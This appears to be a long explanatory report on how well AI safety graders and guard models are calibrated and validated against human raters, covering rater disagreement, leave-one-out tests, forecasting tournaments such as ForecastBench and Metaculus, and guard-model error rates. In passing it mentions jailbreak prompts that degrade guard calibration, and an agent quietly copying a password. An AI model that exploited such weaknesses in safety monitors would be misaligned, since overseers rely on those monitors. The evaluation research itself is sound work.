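*PainterBench* (2026), a test of drawings by language models, uses this formula to choose how many people should rate each drawing. In an earlier collection of creativity ratings, ρ₁ was 0.39, which gives a reliability of 0.84 for the average of eight raters. A grader that gave every drawing its true score would correlate with the human average at √ρₖ, which is 0.62 with one rater and 0.91 with eight. Safety raters can also disagree a great deal. Omar and colleagues report an alpha of only 0.20 among people who rated 350 chatbot conversations for safety.

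The formula treats disagreement as random error, which shrinks as the number of raters grows. But people also disagree about harm for good reasons. Suppose a chatbot explains how to test party drugs for contaminants. A nurse in an addiction clinic might pass the answer because it could prevent a death, and a school counsellor might fail it because it makes drug use seem normal. With a hundred more raters, researchers could measure this split more precisely, but it would still be there.

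Tallam recommends finding out why reviewers disagree before averaging their judgements. If one of them missed a date, the tester should correct the label. If the rubric left something out, the tester should rewrite it and recheck the earlier items. If the disagreement comes from competing priorities, she thinks the institution that uses the system should decide, and she calls leaving the choice to a vote among contractors an abdication. Her approach seems better than Forum AI's final majority vote for a case like the drug-testing answer. The company can adopt a policy, put it in the rubric, and then test whether the grader follows it. It should still publish the original split, so that readers know which labels came from policy.

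The form of the question can also create disagreement. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied items for which more than one rating is correct. If raters must pick one rating, people may tend to choose "harmful" in doubtful cases while a judge model tends to choose "harmless", although both would accept either rating. The tester then counts a disagreement caused only by the forced choice. Guerdan and colleagues found that judges that performed best against forced choices could be among the worst once the test allowed for several correct ratings. For borderline items, it makes sense to ask raters for every rating they could defend.

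Pooling raters can also hide a minority's view. Omar and colleagues tested whether models could substitute for the raters of the 350 conversations. Four models passed when compared with all the raters together, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

### How many people should rate each item?

The Decoder's article on ignored disagreement was based on *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology. Pandita and colleagues looked for the best way to divide a fixed budget of ratings between more items and more raters per item. They fitted a simulator to real datasets in which several people had labelled each item. For each simulated item, the simulator sets a probability for each label, such as 70 per cent "toxic" and 30 per cent "not toxic". It draws labels for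 simulated people and a simulated model A from those probabilities, and labels for model B from the same probabilities mixed with noise. Model A therefore resembles the people more than model B does, and a good test should detect this. Pandita and colleagues tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 raters per item, and recorded when the difference between the models reached statistical significance (a p-value of 0.05 or less).

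The best division depended mainly on the measure. The measures included accuracy against the most common human label, and total variation, which compares each label's share of the human responses with its share of the model's responses. The table shows the smallest budget that reached significance when noise made up 30 per cent of model B's probabilities, and the number of raters per item that gave the lowest p-value at that budget.

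| Dataset | Accuracy: total ratings | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: total ratings | Total variation: raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Offensive text | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |

Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that one, three or five raters per item are often too few, and that tests which reflect the range of human opinion often need more than ten. The table supports this for total variation, but it also shows that 1,000 ratings with 120 raters per item cover only about eight comments. Eight comments might be enough to tell two simulated models apart, but they can't represent the variety of things people say to a chatbot, and they would leave most groups in a reliability diagram empty.

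The advice also changes if the tester wants a precise estimate instead of a significant difference. At the same budgets, the confidence intervals for total variation were narrowest with five to seven raters per item. All these results come from simulations, and Pandita and colleagues say they didn't have the budget to check them with new ratings.

Other studies are similarly divided. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that one rating on each document gave more stable rankings than two ratings on half as many documents. It had only three ratings per document, so it is weak evidence about panels of ten. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item could make results more reproducible at a fixed budget. These numbers may even be too low, because a strict rater tends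 to be strict about every item, and adding items doesn't cancel out such errors. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) included each rater's habits in the simulation, the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100 for the chatbot conversations. For toxic comments, giving separate batches of items to separate sets of raters raised it from 9 to 20.

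A tester who needs only a majority verdict on each item should spend most of the budget on more items. One who wants to know whether a grader's probability of 0.7 for a label matches 70 per cent of experts choosing it could add a smaller set with ten or more raters per item.

### What makes a human baseline fair?

An AI grader's score is easier to interpret next to the score of people who did the same job. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, sets out what a developer should publish about those people, including how many took part, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the AI's. A developer with no human baseline should instead explain why one wasn't appropriate or feasible. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared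 three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found that they included many of its recommended details inconsistently. Academic papers have similar gaps. Tallam cites a review of 284 papers on evaluating long texts, more than half of which didn't report whether their human reviewers agreed with one another.

The tester should define "non-expert" for the subject before recruiting anyone. For the virology paragraph, that might mean someone who studied no biology beyond secondary school. The tester should also ask about people's training and report it, because a crowd worker may be a nurse, and a chemist is neither an expert virologist nor a typical member of the public.

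People and AI should also get the same preparation. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) found that four labelled examples in the prompt improved nearly all the judge models tested. If the AI sees such examples and the crowd workers don't, part of its advantage may come from the examples. Forum AI has its experts practise on scored and ambiguous cases before they join a panel, and a non-expert group could do a shorter version. People and AI should also have the same rubric and tools, because a judge model that can search the web has an unfair advantage over a person with only the transcript.

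The AI grader and the people it is compared with should judge the same items. If the AI scores 70 per cent on one batch and people score 60 per cent on another, the people's batch may have been harder. Using the same items also lets the tester examine the cases where one was right and the other wrong.

Many tests use hundreds of items but very few people. Suppose three non-experts have accuracies of 70, 80 and 90 per cent. Their average is 80 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average accuracy of non-experts in general runs from about 55 to more than 100 per cent. Extra items would hardly narrow it, because the uncertainty comes from having only three people. With 12 people who varied as much, the interval would be about 74 to 86 per cent. A baseline of three people, such as one used by the research organisation RAND, is therefore a weak guide to non-experts as a group.

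Human graders shouldn't know which company's model wrote a response, and they shouldn't see the AI grader's verdict first. Tallam describes a controlled study in which crowd workers labelled subjective items with and without an AI's suggestions. The suggestions didn't make them faster, but made them more confident and pulled their labels towards the AI's. The same model then scored higher when the researchers tested it against those labels. A developer that asks experts to check its grader's verdicts could get a high agreement rate in the same way.

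Crowd workers who are paid a fixed fee per item earn more per hour by reading less, so their baseline would measure hurried work. An hourly rate removes that incentive. If the workers give probabilities, a bonus based on the Brier score rewards them for stating their real confidence.

### The leave-one-out test

The same few experts often supply both the reference labels and the human baseline. A common mistake in this case is to score the AI against the average of all the experts, but each expert against the average of the other experts.

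Suppose three experts and an AI score the severity of agent actions, each with independent random errors of variance 1. The average of all three experts has an error variance of 1/3, so the AI's expected squared distance from it is 1 + 1/3 = 1.33. The average of two experts has an error variance of 1/2, so each expert's expected squared distance from the average of the other two is 1 + 1/2 = 1.50. The AI therefore appears 11 per cent better than the experts, although it is equally accurate. With ten experts the false advantage falls to about 1 per cent, but panels of that size are rare.

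Leaving each expert's own score in the average makes a larger error in the other direction. The expert's expected squared distance drops to 0.67, half the AI's, because each expert is partly compared with their own score. The fair method is to remove one expert and compare both that expert's score and the AI's with the average of the remaining experts.

Calderon and colleagues built their alternative annotator test on this idea. It needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 items. Suppose three experts score one agent action 4, 6 and 8 out of 10, and the AI scores it 7. The test leaves out each expert in turn and measures how far that expert's score and the AI's score each are from the other two experts' scores, using the square root of the average squared difference.

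| Expert removed | Remaining scores | Expert's distance | AI's distance | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored 4 | 6 and 8 | 3.16 | 1.00 | AI |
| Scored 6 | 4 and 8 | 2.00 | 2.24 | Expert |
| Scored 8 | 4 and 6 | 3.16 | 2.24 | AI |

The tester repeats this for every item. For each expert, ρ_AI is the share of items on which the AI is at least as close as the expert, and ρ_expert is the share on which the expert is at least as close as the AI. Ties count for both. A paired t-test then checks whether

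ρ_AI > ρ_expert − ε

where ε is an allowance for the lower cost of the AI. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 when the human raters are experts and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. After a correction for running several tests at once, the AI passes if it beats at least half the experts.

Because of this allowance, an AI can pass while doing somewhat worse than the experts. Suppose the AI is at least as close as an expert on 70 per cent of items, and the expert is at least as close as the AI on 80 per cent. The difference of 0.1 is within the allowance (ε) of 0.2. With 100 items, the p-value is 0.08 and the AI doesn't beat this expert, but with 200 items and the same percentages, the p-value is 0.02 before the correction. A developer who wants to show that its safety grader is as good as experts should set ε to zero, or at least report the result at several values of ε.

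Calderon and colleagues tested six models, and on nine of ten datasets at least one model passed with some form of prompt. The models were from 2024 and earlier, such as GPT-4o, so the pass rates are out of date, but the results still show that a single verdict on whether AI can replace experts can hide differences within a task. On a dataset of expert ratings of the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer teenagers, every model passed on sensitivity but failed on four of the ten criteria.

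Calderon and colleagues also prove that for yes-or-no labels, a grader that always gives the majority vote gets the highest possible score on their measure. The test therefore favours agreement with the majority even when the majority is wrong. If an AI notices that an agent quietly copied a password, and two of three experts miss it, the AI scores lower than if it had missed it too.

The test also needs each person's labels across many items, which crowdsourced datasets often lack. Omar and colleagues' newer test works without them. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each item, then replaces one of the three with the AI's label and measures how much agreement falls. By default, the AI passes if the data show that disagreement rises by less than 10 per cent. If three people have an alpha of 0.70, their disagreement is 0.30, so the mixed group's alpha must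 stay above 0.67.

Omar and colleagues ran the test with 18 models on 20 datasets, and the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations when they reasoned before answering. On a set of images with known correct labels, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. The average person was 94 per cent accurate on those images, so this is good evidence that the test works when people are mostly right. It works less well when people hardly agree. In simulations, an AI that answered at random could pass when human alpha was below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only at 0.2 or above. Human alpha for the chatbot conversations is right at that limit. Like the earlier test, this one can't detect mistakes that the AI shares with people.

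### Mixed models of graders and items

A grader may fail one of these tests because it is too lenient about everything, too lenient about its own company's model, or unreliable on a few kinds of item. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, proposes a statistical model that estimates such effects together.

The method starts from the idea that each score from 1 to 10 reflects a position φ on a hidden continuous scale, with cut-points dividing the scale into ten bands. The simplest version has one effect for the kind of grader:

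φ = β₀ + β₁X

where X is +1 for the AI and −1 for a human. The difference between AI and human is therefore 2β₁. For any score j, the model sets the log-odds of a score of j or lower at the cut-point above j minus φ.

Suppose that for a typical agent action φ is 0.5 for the human expert and −0.5 for the AI, and the cut-point between scores of 5 and 6 is at 0. The expert then has a 62 per cent chance of scoring the action 6 or more, and the AI has a 38 per cent chance. If the company investigates every action scored 6 or more, it is less likely to investigate this one when the AI does the grading. The method also gives a range of uncertainty for the difference in φ, and the tester can decide in advance how small a difference to ignore. Dubois and colleagues mention a common choice of 0.18 either side of zero. A difference of 0.18 would raise a 50 per cent chance to between 54 and 55 per cent.

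Other terms help to explain where a difference comes from. Combining several that Dubois and colleagues describe gives:

φ = average + kind of grader + individual grader + item + (grader × item)

The term for the individual grader shows whether one expert is stricter than the rest. The item term accounts for differences between items, since erasing customer records deserves a higher score than restarting a test server. The last term covers cases where a particular grader scores a particular item unusually high or low. To test for favouritism, the tester adds one term for the model that produced each response and another for the combination of that model and the grader.

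Statisticians call this a mixed model because it combines the effect being studied, such as whether the grader is human or AI, with the effects of individual graders and items, which it treats as samples from larger populations. This helps the tester draw conclusions about experts and agent actions beyond those in the test, with more uncertainty when there are only three experts.

The simplest version can miss serious errors. A grader whose errors cancel, like the one that gave 5 and 7 to actions that experts scored 2 and 10, would have a grader effect close to zero. Only the grader × item term would show these errors, and estimating it well requires repeated scores or several graders of each kind.

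Dubois and colleagues use simulated data in all their examples, so the examples show how to do the analysis but not how real safety graders behave. In the main example, a researcher called Florence compares an AI grader's scores with her own on 100 responses and finds that the AI's are lower. With only one human in the data, she can't tell whether the AI is strict or she is generous. To find out, she would need several more people to grade the same responses.

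## What can a tournament show about graders?

Forecasting tournaments can test graders' calibration, but pairwise tournaments mostly hide it. In a pairwise tournament, the tester shows the grader two responses, asks which is safer, and uses many such comparisons to rank the responses or the models that wrote them. Testers often use this method to avoid the question Florence couldn't answer, whether the AI was strict or she was generous, because it doesn't require scores. In a forecasting tournament, the graders themselves compete. AI systems, experts and non-experts give probabilities for the same questions, and a scoring rule ranks them once the answers are known.

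### Ranking responses in pairs

Many pairwise rankings use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each contestant a strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

A program finds the strengths that best fit the recorded wins and losses. Elo ratings, familiar from chess, express the same model on a different scale:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

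where R is a contestant's rating. A lead of 100 points gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)) = 0.64, so the higher-rated contestant should win about 64 per cent of matches. A lead of 400 points gives 91 per cent.

A tournament is convenient when nobody knows the right answer. Bailey (2025), in *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains*, used one to rank AI agents that had discussed problems with no agreed solution. Agents that could revise their own instructions during the discussions ranked above those that couldn't. The ranking shows whose answers the judge preferred, but not whether any of the answers were good.

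A tournament tests discrimination, so it can't detect any error that leaves the order of the actions intact. Suppose the grader that scored five agent actions three points below the expert panel now judges a tournament between those actions, and the less severe action wins each match. The grader picks the experts' winner in all ten possible pairs. If the developer then adds two points to every score, the winners stay the same, but the number of actions scoring 6 or more rises from one to three. A company that investigates at 6 would then investigate three actions instead of one. The tournament would also miss the fault in the grader that gave 5 and 7 to actions the experts scored 2 and 10.

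Elo ratings have no fixed zero. Adding 500 points to every contestant's rating changes none of the predicted results, so the top-rated model may still be dangerous. If a decision depends on a fixed safety limit, the tester could include some responses that experts have already scored and see which of them each new response beats.

### Scoring the graders' probabilities

A forecasting tournament needs a proper score, such as the Brier score (the average squared gap between probability and outcome), so that contestants do best by giving their real estimates. Suppose every question concerns an event with a 70 per cent chance of happening. One grader always gives 0.7 and another always gives 0.9. Their expected Brier scores are

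0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

0.7 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25

The overconfident grader has a worse expected score, but it does better on most questions. Its score is 0.08 lower (better) when the event happens, which is 70% of the time, and 0.32 higher when it doesn't. The difference between the two graders' scores therefore has a standard deviation of 0.40 × √(0.7 × 0.3) = 0.183 per question. Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.183 / √n, so the expected gap of 0.04 equals two standard errors when n is about 84.

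In a contest with only 20 questions, the overconfident grader would finish ahead about 11 per cent of the time. With 84 questions, the observed gap has only about a 50 per cent chance of reaching two standard errors, and raising that chance to 80 per cent takes about 170 questions. Strong contestants' scores often differ by less than 0.04. If the gap were half as large and the spread the same, a 50 per cent chance would take 336 questions instead of 84.

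### ForecastBench

The most complete tournaments of this kind ask about real-world events, so they don't need a panel of judges to decide the right answers. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has both an expert and a non-expert baseline. It takes some questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and generates others by applying templates to databases of, for instance, share prices and armed conflicts. In *ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, members of the public, superforecasters and language models answered 200 questions, and the superforecasters beat the best model.

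Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Their expertise is in forecasting, so a superforecaster may know no more about virology than the crowd worker who approved the melatonin answer.

AI systems have overtaken the public at forecasting, but not superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that the public's median forecast fell from second place to 22nd in the year to October 2025. The best model in the report, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better).

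By July 2026, several AI systems had come close to the superforecasters' accuracy, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One-sided tests of whether the superforecasters were more accurate gave a p-value of 0.41 for the top system, from the company Cassi AI, and p-values between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. On dataset questions, 17 AI entries were ahead of the superforecasters in early results. The superforecasters' median was still first overall in early July, according to Lightning Rod Labs' *AI reaches human superforecaster range*.

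"Parity" overstates this result. A p-value of 0.41 means the test didn't detect a significant difference, which can also happen when the data are too few to reveal a real one. To support a claim of equality, the Institute would have to choose the largest gap it was willing to ignore and show that the true gap was probably smaller.

The comparison also breaks the rule that people and AI should judge the same items. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, and the newest models answer different questions. The Institute therefore estimates how hard each question was and adjusts everyone's scores accordingly. It acknowledges that this comparison becomes less reliable with time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

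The superforecasters' scores suggest how much the comparison can change. ForecastBench converts the adjusted Brier score into a Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Always answering 0.5 scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. On market questions, the superforecasters had an index of 80.3 in April 2026, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. *The Copier Line*, a reanalysis of data from August, gives 75.6. Both figures are based on forecasts made in 2024. Some questions may have resolved in between, but part of the fall may come from the adjustment. *The Copier Line* also notes that the overall score gives the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions the same weight as their 521 dataset questions, so half of the human baseline depends on fewer questions than the 84 in the worked example.

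### AI against professionals on Metaculus

The forecasting platform Metaculus asks AI systems and people the same questions at the same time. Its experts are ten Pro Forecasters, chosen for their records on the platform and for explaining their reasoning clearly. In the contest described in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, 173 AI forecasting systems, or bots, competed on 297 questions in early 2026, and the Pros answered 99 of these. Metaculus combined the ten Pros into one team and the ten best bots into another, using the median forecast for yes-or-no questions. It then compared the teams with a version of log loss:

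score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. If an event happens after the Pros gave it 0.70 and the bots 0.69, the bots score −1.4. The table shows the bot team's average in each season. For summer 2026 it comes from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Statistically significant win for the Pros? |
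|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

If the bots gave an event a probability of 0.57, the Pros gave it 0.70, and it happened, the bots would score −20. By summer 2026, the average gap between the two teams was smaller than the difference between forecasts of 0.69 and 0.70. The p-value for the summer contest was 0.935, so the contest can't show which team was better.

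Individual Pros still did well. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four of the ten did so in summer.

People without a Pro's record can enter the Metaculus Cup, an open contest held each season. Humans took the top two places in spring 2026. AI systems came first, second and fifth in the summer contest, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AI appears to have done better here than against the Pros, who had a narrow lead over it that season, but the Cup has only about fifty questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* described humans and AI as statistically tied before the AI victory, and one more win on so few questions is weak evidence against a tie.

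### Calibration behind the rankings

Neither the Institute's July announcement nor Metaculus's spring analysis reports calibration separately from the overall score. Their proper scores combine calibration with discrimination, which is how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. A contestant can therefore rank first because of better discrimination, even if its probabilities are too extreme.

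A Brier score puts an upper limit on miscalibration, because resolution can't exceed uncertainty and so the reliability term can't exceed the whole score. If the superforecasters' April index on market questions were an ordinary Brier score, it would be 0.039, and the root-mean-square gap between their probabilities and the observed frequencies could be at most √0.039, or about 20 percentage points. GPT-4.5's score of 0.101 allows a gap of up to 32 points. These limits are too loose to help much in setting a cut-off, and they are approximate because the scores are adjusted for difficulty.

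Calibration can also differ between kinds of question in the same tournament. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* reports that applying one correction to all questions could pull well-calibrated extreme forecasts too far towards the middle, so its forecasting system adds a separate adjustment for each source of questions. A single calibration figure for ForecastBench might therefore describe neither its market questions nor its dataset questions well. The organisers already have the probabilities and outcomes they would need to publish a reliability diagram for each kind.

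### Copied answers, correlated questions and selective entry

If a test uses past events, a model's training data may include the outcomes, and developers' stated knowledge cut-offs don't reliably show what that data includes. Asking about future events removes that problem, but contestants can still copy other people's forecasts. When ForecastBench gave GPT-4.5 market prices, the model's forecasts correlated with them at 0.994, and 26 of 122 matched exactly. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, suspects other entrants of looking up the prices.

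*The Copier Line* calculates that a contestant who always repeated the price shown would have scored 70.9 on market questions in August. The superforecasters scored 4.7 points more and Cassi's system 5.7 more, but more than three-quarters of the forecasters did worse than the copier. A respectable position on that leaderboard is therefore poor evidence of forecasting skill. Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots so that the bots can't copy them. An organiser testing safety graders would likewise have to hide the experts' verdicts from the graders.

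Correlated questions provide less information about contestants' skill than the same number of independent ones. Suppose a tournament asks seven questions about the safeguards of each of 12 new models, 84 in all. If one model's safeguards are unexpectedly weak, the same contestants will lose points on all seven of its questions. If the score differences between contestants have a correlation of 0.5 within each model's seven questions, the 84 questions carry only as much information as 84 / (1 + 6 × 0.5) = 21 independent ones. Metaculus gives some related questions less weight in the bots-only part of its contest. In spring 2026, the same ten bots ranked highest with or without these weights.

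Developers can also enter many systems and publicise the one that wins. Suppose 20 systems are all slightly worse than the superforecasters, and each has a 5 per cent chance of finishing ahead through luck. If their luck is independent, the chance that at least one finishes ahead is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel made this objection to ForecastBench: "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." Metaculus guards against this by choosing the bot team based on questions that the Pros don't answer, then comparing the teams on the other questions.

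A contestant who answered only the easiest questions could have an excellent average score. ForecastBench requires models to answer 95 per cent of the questions and fills in the rest with 0.5, while Metaculus ranks bots by total score, which favours those that answer more. Selection among the human contestants is harder to correct for. The humans in the Metaculus Cup are volunteers who enjoy forecasting, so beating most of them doesn't show that a bot would beat most virologists or most crowd workers.

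### Individuals and crowds

A crowd's median usually scores better than a typical member because individual errors partly cancel. Suppose three people assign probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 to events that happen 70 per cent of the time. Their expected Brier scores are 0.25, 0.21 and 0.25, which average 0.237, while their median of 0.7 scores 0.21. ForecastBench compares AI systems with the superforecasters' median. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* objected that this was unfair to a single model.

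Good Judgment complains of the opposite. The superforecasters had to answer many questions quickly and without working in teams. Good Judgment estimates that about eight of them answered each question, while its own basic service uses at least 16. Both complaints are reasonable because they concern different decisions. A company that wants to replace one expert reviewer with an AI grader should compare the grader with individual experts. If the grader would replace a panel, the company should compare it with the combined judgement of a panel working in its usual way.

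Pooling also helps AI systems, up to a point. In spring 2026, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, and larger teams did worse. In summer, the ten best bots together scored −0.26, while all 274 together scored −12.08, because weak bots outnumbered strong ones and an unweighted median counts them all equally.

Weak graders can be useful if their votes are weighted by accuracy. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, pooled the votes of AI judges on pairs of responses whose correct winner was known. The method gives each judge's vote a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the judge's accuracy on labelled pairs. A judge that is right 70 per cent of the time has a weight of 0.85, and one that is right 30 per cent of the time has a weight of −0.85, so the second judge's vote counts just as strongly for the response it rejected. Suppose two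 judges with 70 per cent accuracy choose response A and one with 30 per cent accuracy chooses B. If the judges make their mistakes independently, the odds in favour of A are (7/3)³, or 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93 per cent.

Li tested whether it is better to keep only the most accurate judges or all of them, using four general benchmarks with between 38 and 174 judges each. Li used half of each dataset to estimate the judges' weights and fit a final correction to the pooled probability, and the other half to test the result. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs, the five best judges had a log loss of 0.589 before the correction, compared with 1.224 for all 38. After the correction, the full panel did slightly better, at 0.016 compared with 0.019. On RewardBench 2, the full panel led by 0.006 to 0.013. Li concludes that testers should keep weak judges if their votes are readable and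 add information.

However, the corrected figures look too good. A simple majority vote was right on only 70 per cent of the JudgeBench pairs, yet after correction its log loss was 0.023, equivalent to assigning the correct response a probability of about 98 per cent every time. A correction that only rescales the pooled probability shouldn't be able to identify which 30 per cent of the majority's choices were wrong. The low loss could arise if the dataset nearly always coded the correct response in the same way, because the correction would then favour that code. Until someone rules this out, the results are weak evidence for keeping every judge. The argument for weighting votes by past accuracy doesn't depend on these results.

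### From forecasts to safety verdicts

Some Metaculus questions are about AI. In spring 2026, contestants forecast whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March and whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May. The summer Cup included questions about restrictions on data centres. Someone could forecast all of these well by following companies and governments closely, without being able to tell whether a paragraph of virology would help someone build a weapon. ForecastBench's conflict data concern harm to people, but not harm caused by AI.

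LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, is closer in subject because it asks people to forecast AI progress. One of its questions was when AI would match superforecasters on ForecastBench. But a survey of people can't show how well AI forecasters would do on the same questions.

Results can also change with the form of the question. Against the Pros in spring 2026, the bot team scored +3.47 on numeric questions, −2.51 on yes-or-no questions and −5.02 on multiple-choice questions, although there were only nine multiple-choice questions. Conditional questions may be harder for AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Institute tested them about a year earlier. Safety teams often need conditional forecasts, such as how much a new filter would reduce the chance that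 users get round a model's safeguards.

A tournament result also depends on the whole forecasting system, much as a grader's calibration depends on its model, prompt and rubric. Metaculus ran many models with the same short prompt and a news search. Its best entry, GPT-5.1 with extra reasoning, came 18th of 173, behind more elaborate systems. That entry averaged 11.3 points per question against Metaculus's other in-house bots, while GPT-5.1 with its standard amount of reasoning averaged 4.6. A judge model that reads one transcript and answers immediately may therefore do much worse than a forecasting system built on the same model.

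None of these contests includes questions about whether a response is harmful or how severe an agent's mistake was. Organisers could use the same scoring rules for such questions, but contestants would then be forecasting a panel's verdict instead of an event. To include experts among the contestants, organisers would need a second group of experts or the leave-one-out method.

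## Are AI safety graders well calibrated?

On the published evidence, AI safety graders are mostly not well calibrated. Guard models tend to give probabilities near 0 or 1, and they are wrong more often than those probabilities imply. The best recent language models state more realistic probabilities, but researchers have shown this on quiz questions, not safety verdicts. On severity scales, the best judge models put agents' mistakes in nearly the right order, yet two of them can score the same incident several points apart. When three experts in chemical and biological safety scored the same dialogues as a judge model, the judge scored the worst dialogues much too favourably.

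### Guard models' probabilities

In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested nine open guard models on 12 public datasets. All nine could classify a chatbot's responses, and six could also classify users' prompts. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of those six on seven sets of prompts.

| Guard model | Average ECE | Lowest on any dataset | Highest on any dataset |
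|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.144 | 0.044 | 0.338 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.161 | 0.076 | 0.334 |
| Aegis Guard Permissive | 0.220 | 0.082 | 0.594 |
| Aegis Guard Defensive | 0.227 | 0.080 | 0.505 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.229 | 0.122 | 0.347 |
| Llama Guard | 0.285 | 0.090 | 0.681 |

The graders were commonly overconfident. On one set of prompts, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard assigned confidence above 90 per cent to most of their verdicts. WildGuard's expected calibration error (ECE) on that set was 0.197, so its verdicts were right roughly 20 percentage points less often than its confidence implied.

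A grader's average calibration is a poor guide to its calibration on any one dataset. WildGuard had the best average, but its worst result was on a set of OpenAI prompts, where the original Llama Guard had its best result. A developer choosing between the two would have to test them on messages like those its users send.

On responses, the nine models' average ECE ranged from 0.114 to 0.280. Under jailbreak attacks (prompts written to get round safety rules), the models were generally worse calibrated on the prompts than on the responses. Liu and colleagues suspect that these prompts differ more from the models' training data than the responses do. Calibration also depended on which chatbot wrote the response. WildGuard's ECE was 0.092 for responses from the chatbot Qwen and 0.373 for those from Koala, although each chatbot supplied only a small part of the data.

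Those guard models are at least two years old, and some newer ones have better calibration figures. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average ECE of 0.0875 for its own model, LLaDA-Guard. Most guard models read a text and predict the word "safe" or "unsafe". LLaDA-Guard instead estimates how probable the text would be if it were safe and if it were unsafe, and compares the two. Qwen3Guard was among the most accurate models in the paper's comparison, but it had a much higher ECE than LLaDA-Guard and was wrong with over 90 per cent confidence on a larger share of items.

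*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) gives an even lower ECE, 0.043, for a guard that checks images as well as text. *ProbGuard* (2026) claims the largest improvement, with an average Brier score 91 per cent lower than Llama Guard 3's, 81 per cent lower than ShieldGemma's and 85 per cent lower than Qwen3Guard's. But ProbGuard estimates the risk before the chatbot has finished its response, while Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma classify the text they are given, so they were tested on forecasts they weren't designed to make. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard, which had an ECE of 0.098, is a fairer comparison.

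In each of these three papers, the guard with the best figure is the researchers' own, and the datasets differ, so the figures can't be ranked against one another.

Adding a second model to check the guard doesn't remove the miscalibration. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained checker models to predict whether a guard's verdict was right. On 13 datasets not used in training, the best pairing of checker and guard had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.206.

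### Judge models' stated confidence

In August 2025, Tian and colleagues had 14 judge models choose the better of two answers and give a confidence level for each choice. They used JudgeBench, whose 350 pairs each contain a correct answer and one with a subtle mistake. The questions cover general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, not safety. The table shows results for six of the models.

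| Judge model | Accuracy | ECE | Approximate average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77% | 0.118 | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 0.180 | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 0.264 | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 0.393 | 89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42% | 0.474 | 89% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20% | 0.742 | 95% |

The last column is the sum of each model's accuracy and its ECE. This sum equals the model's average confidence if the model is overconfident at every confidence level. For 13 of the 14 models, the sum is between 82 and 95 per cent, although their accuracies ranged from 20 to 77 per cent. The weak judges were apparently about as confident as the strong ones, so the ECEs differed mainly because the accuracies did.

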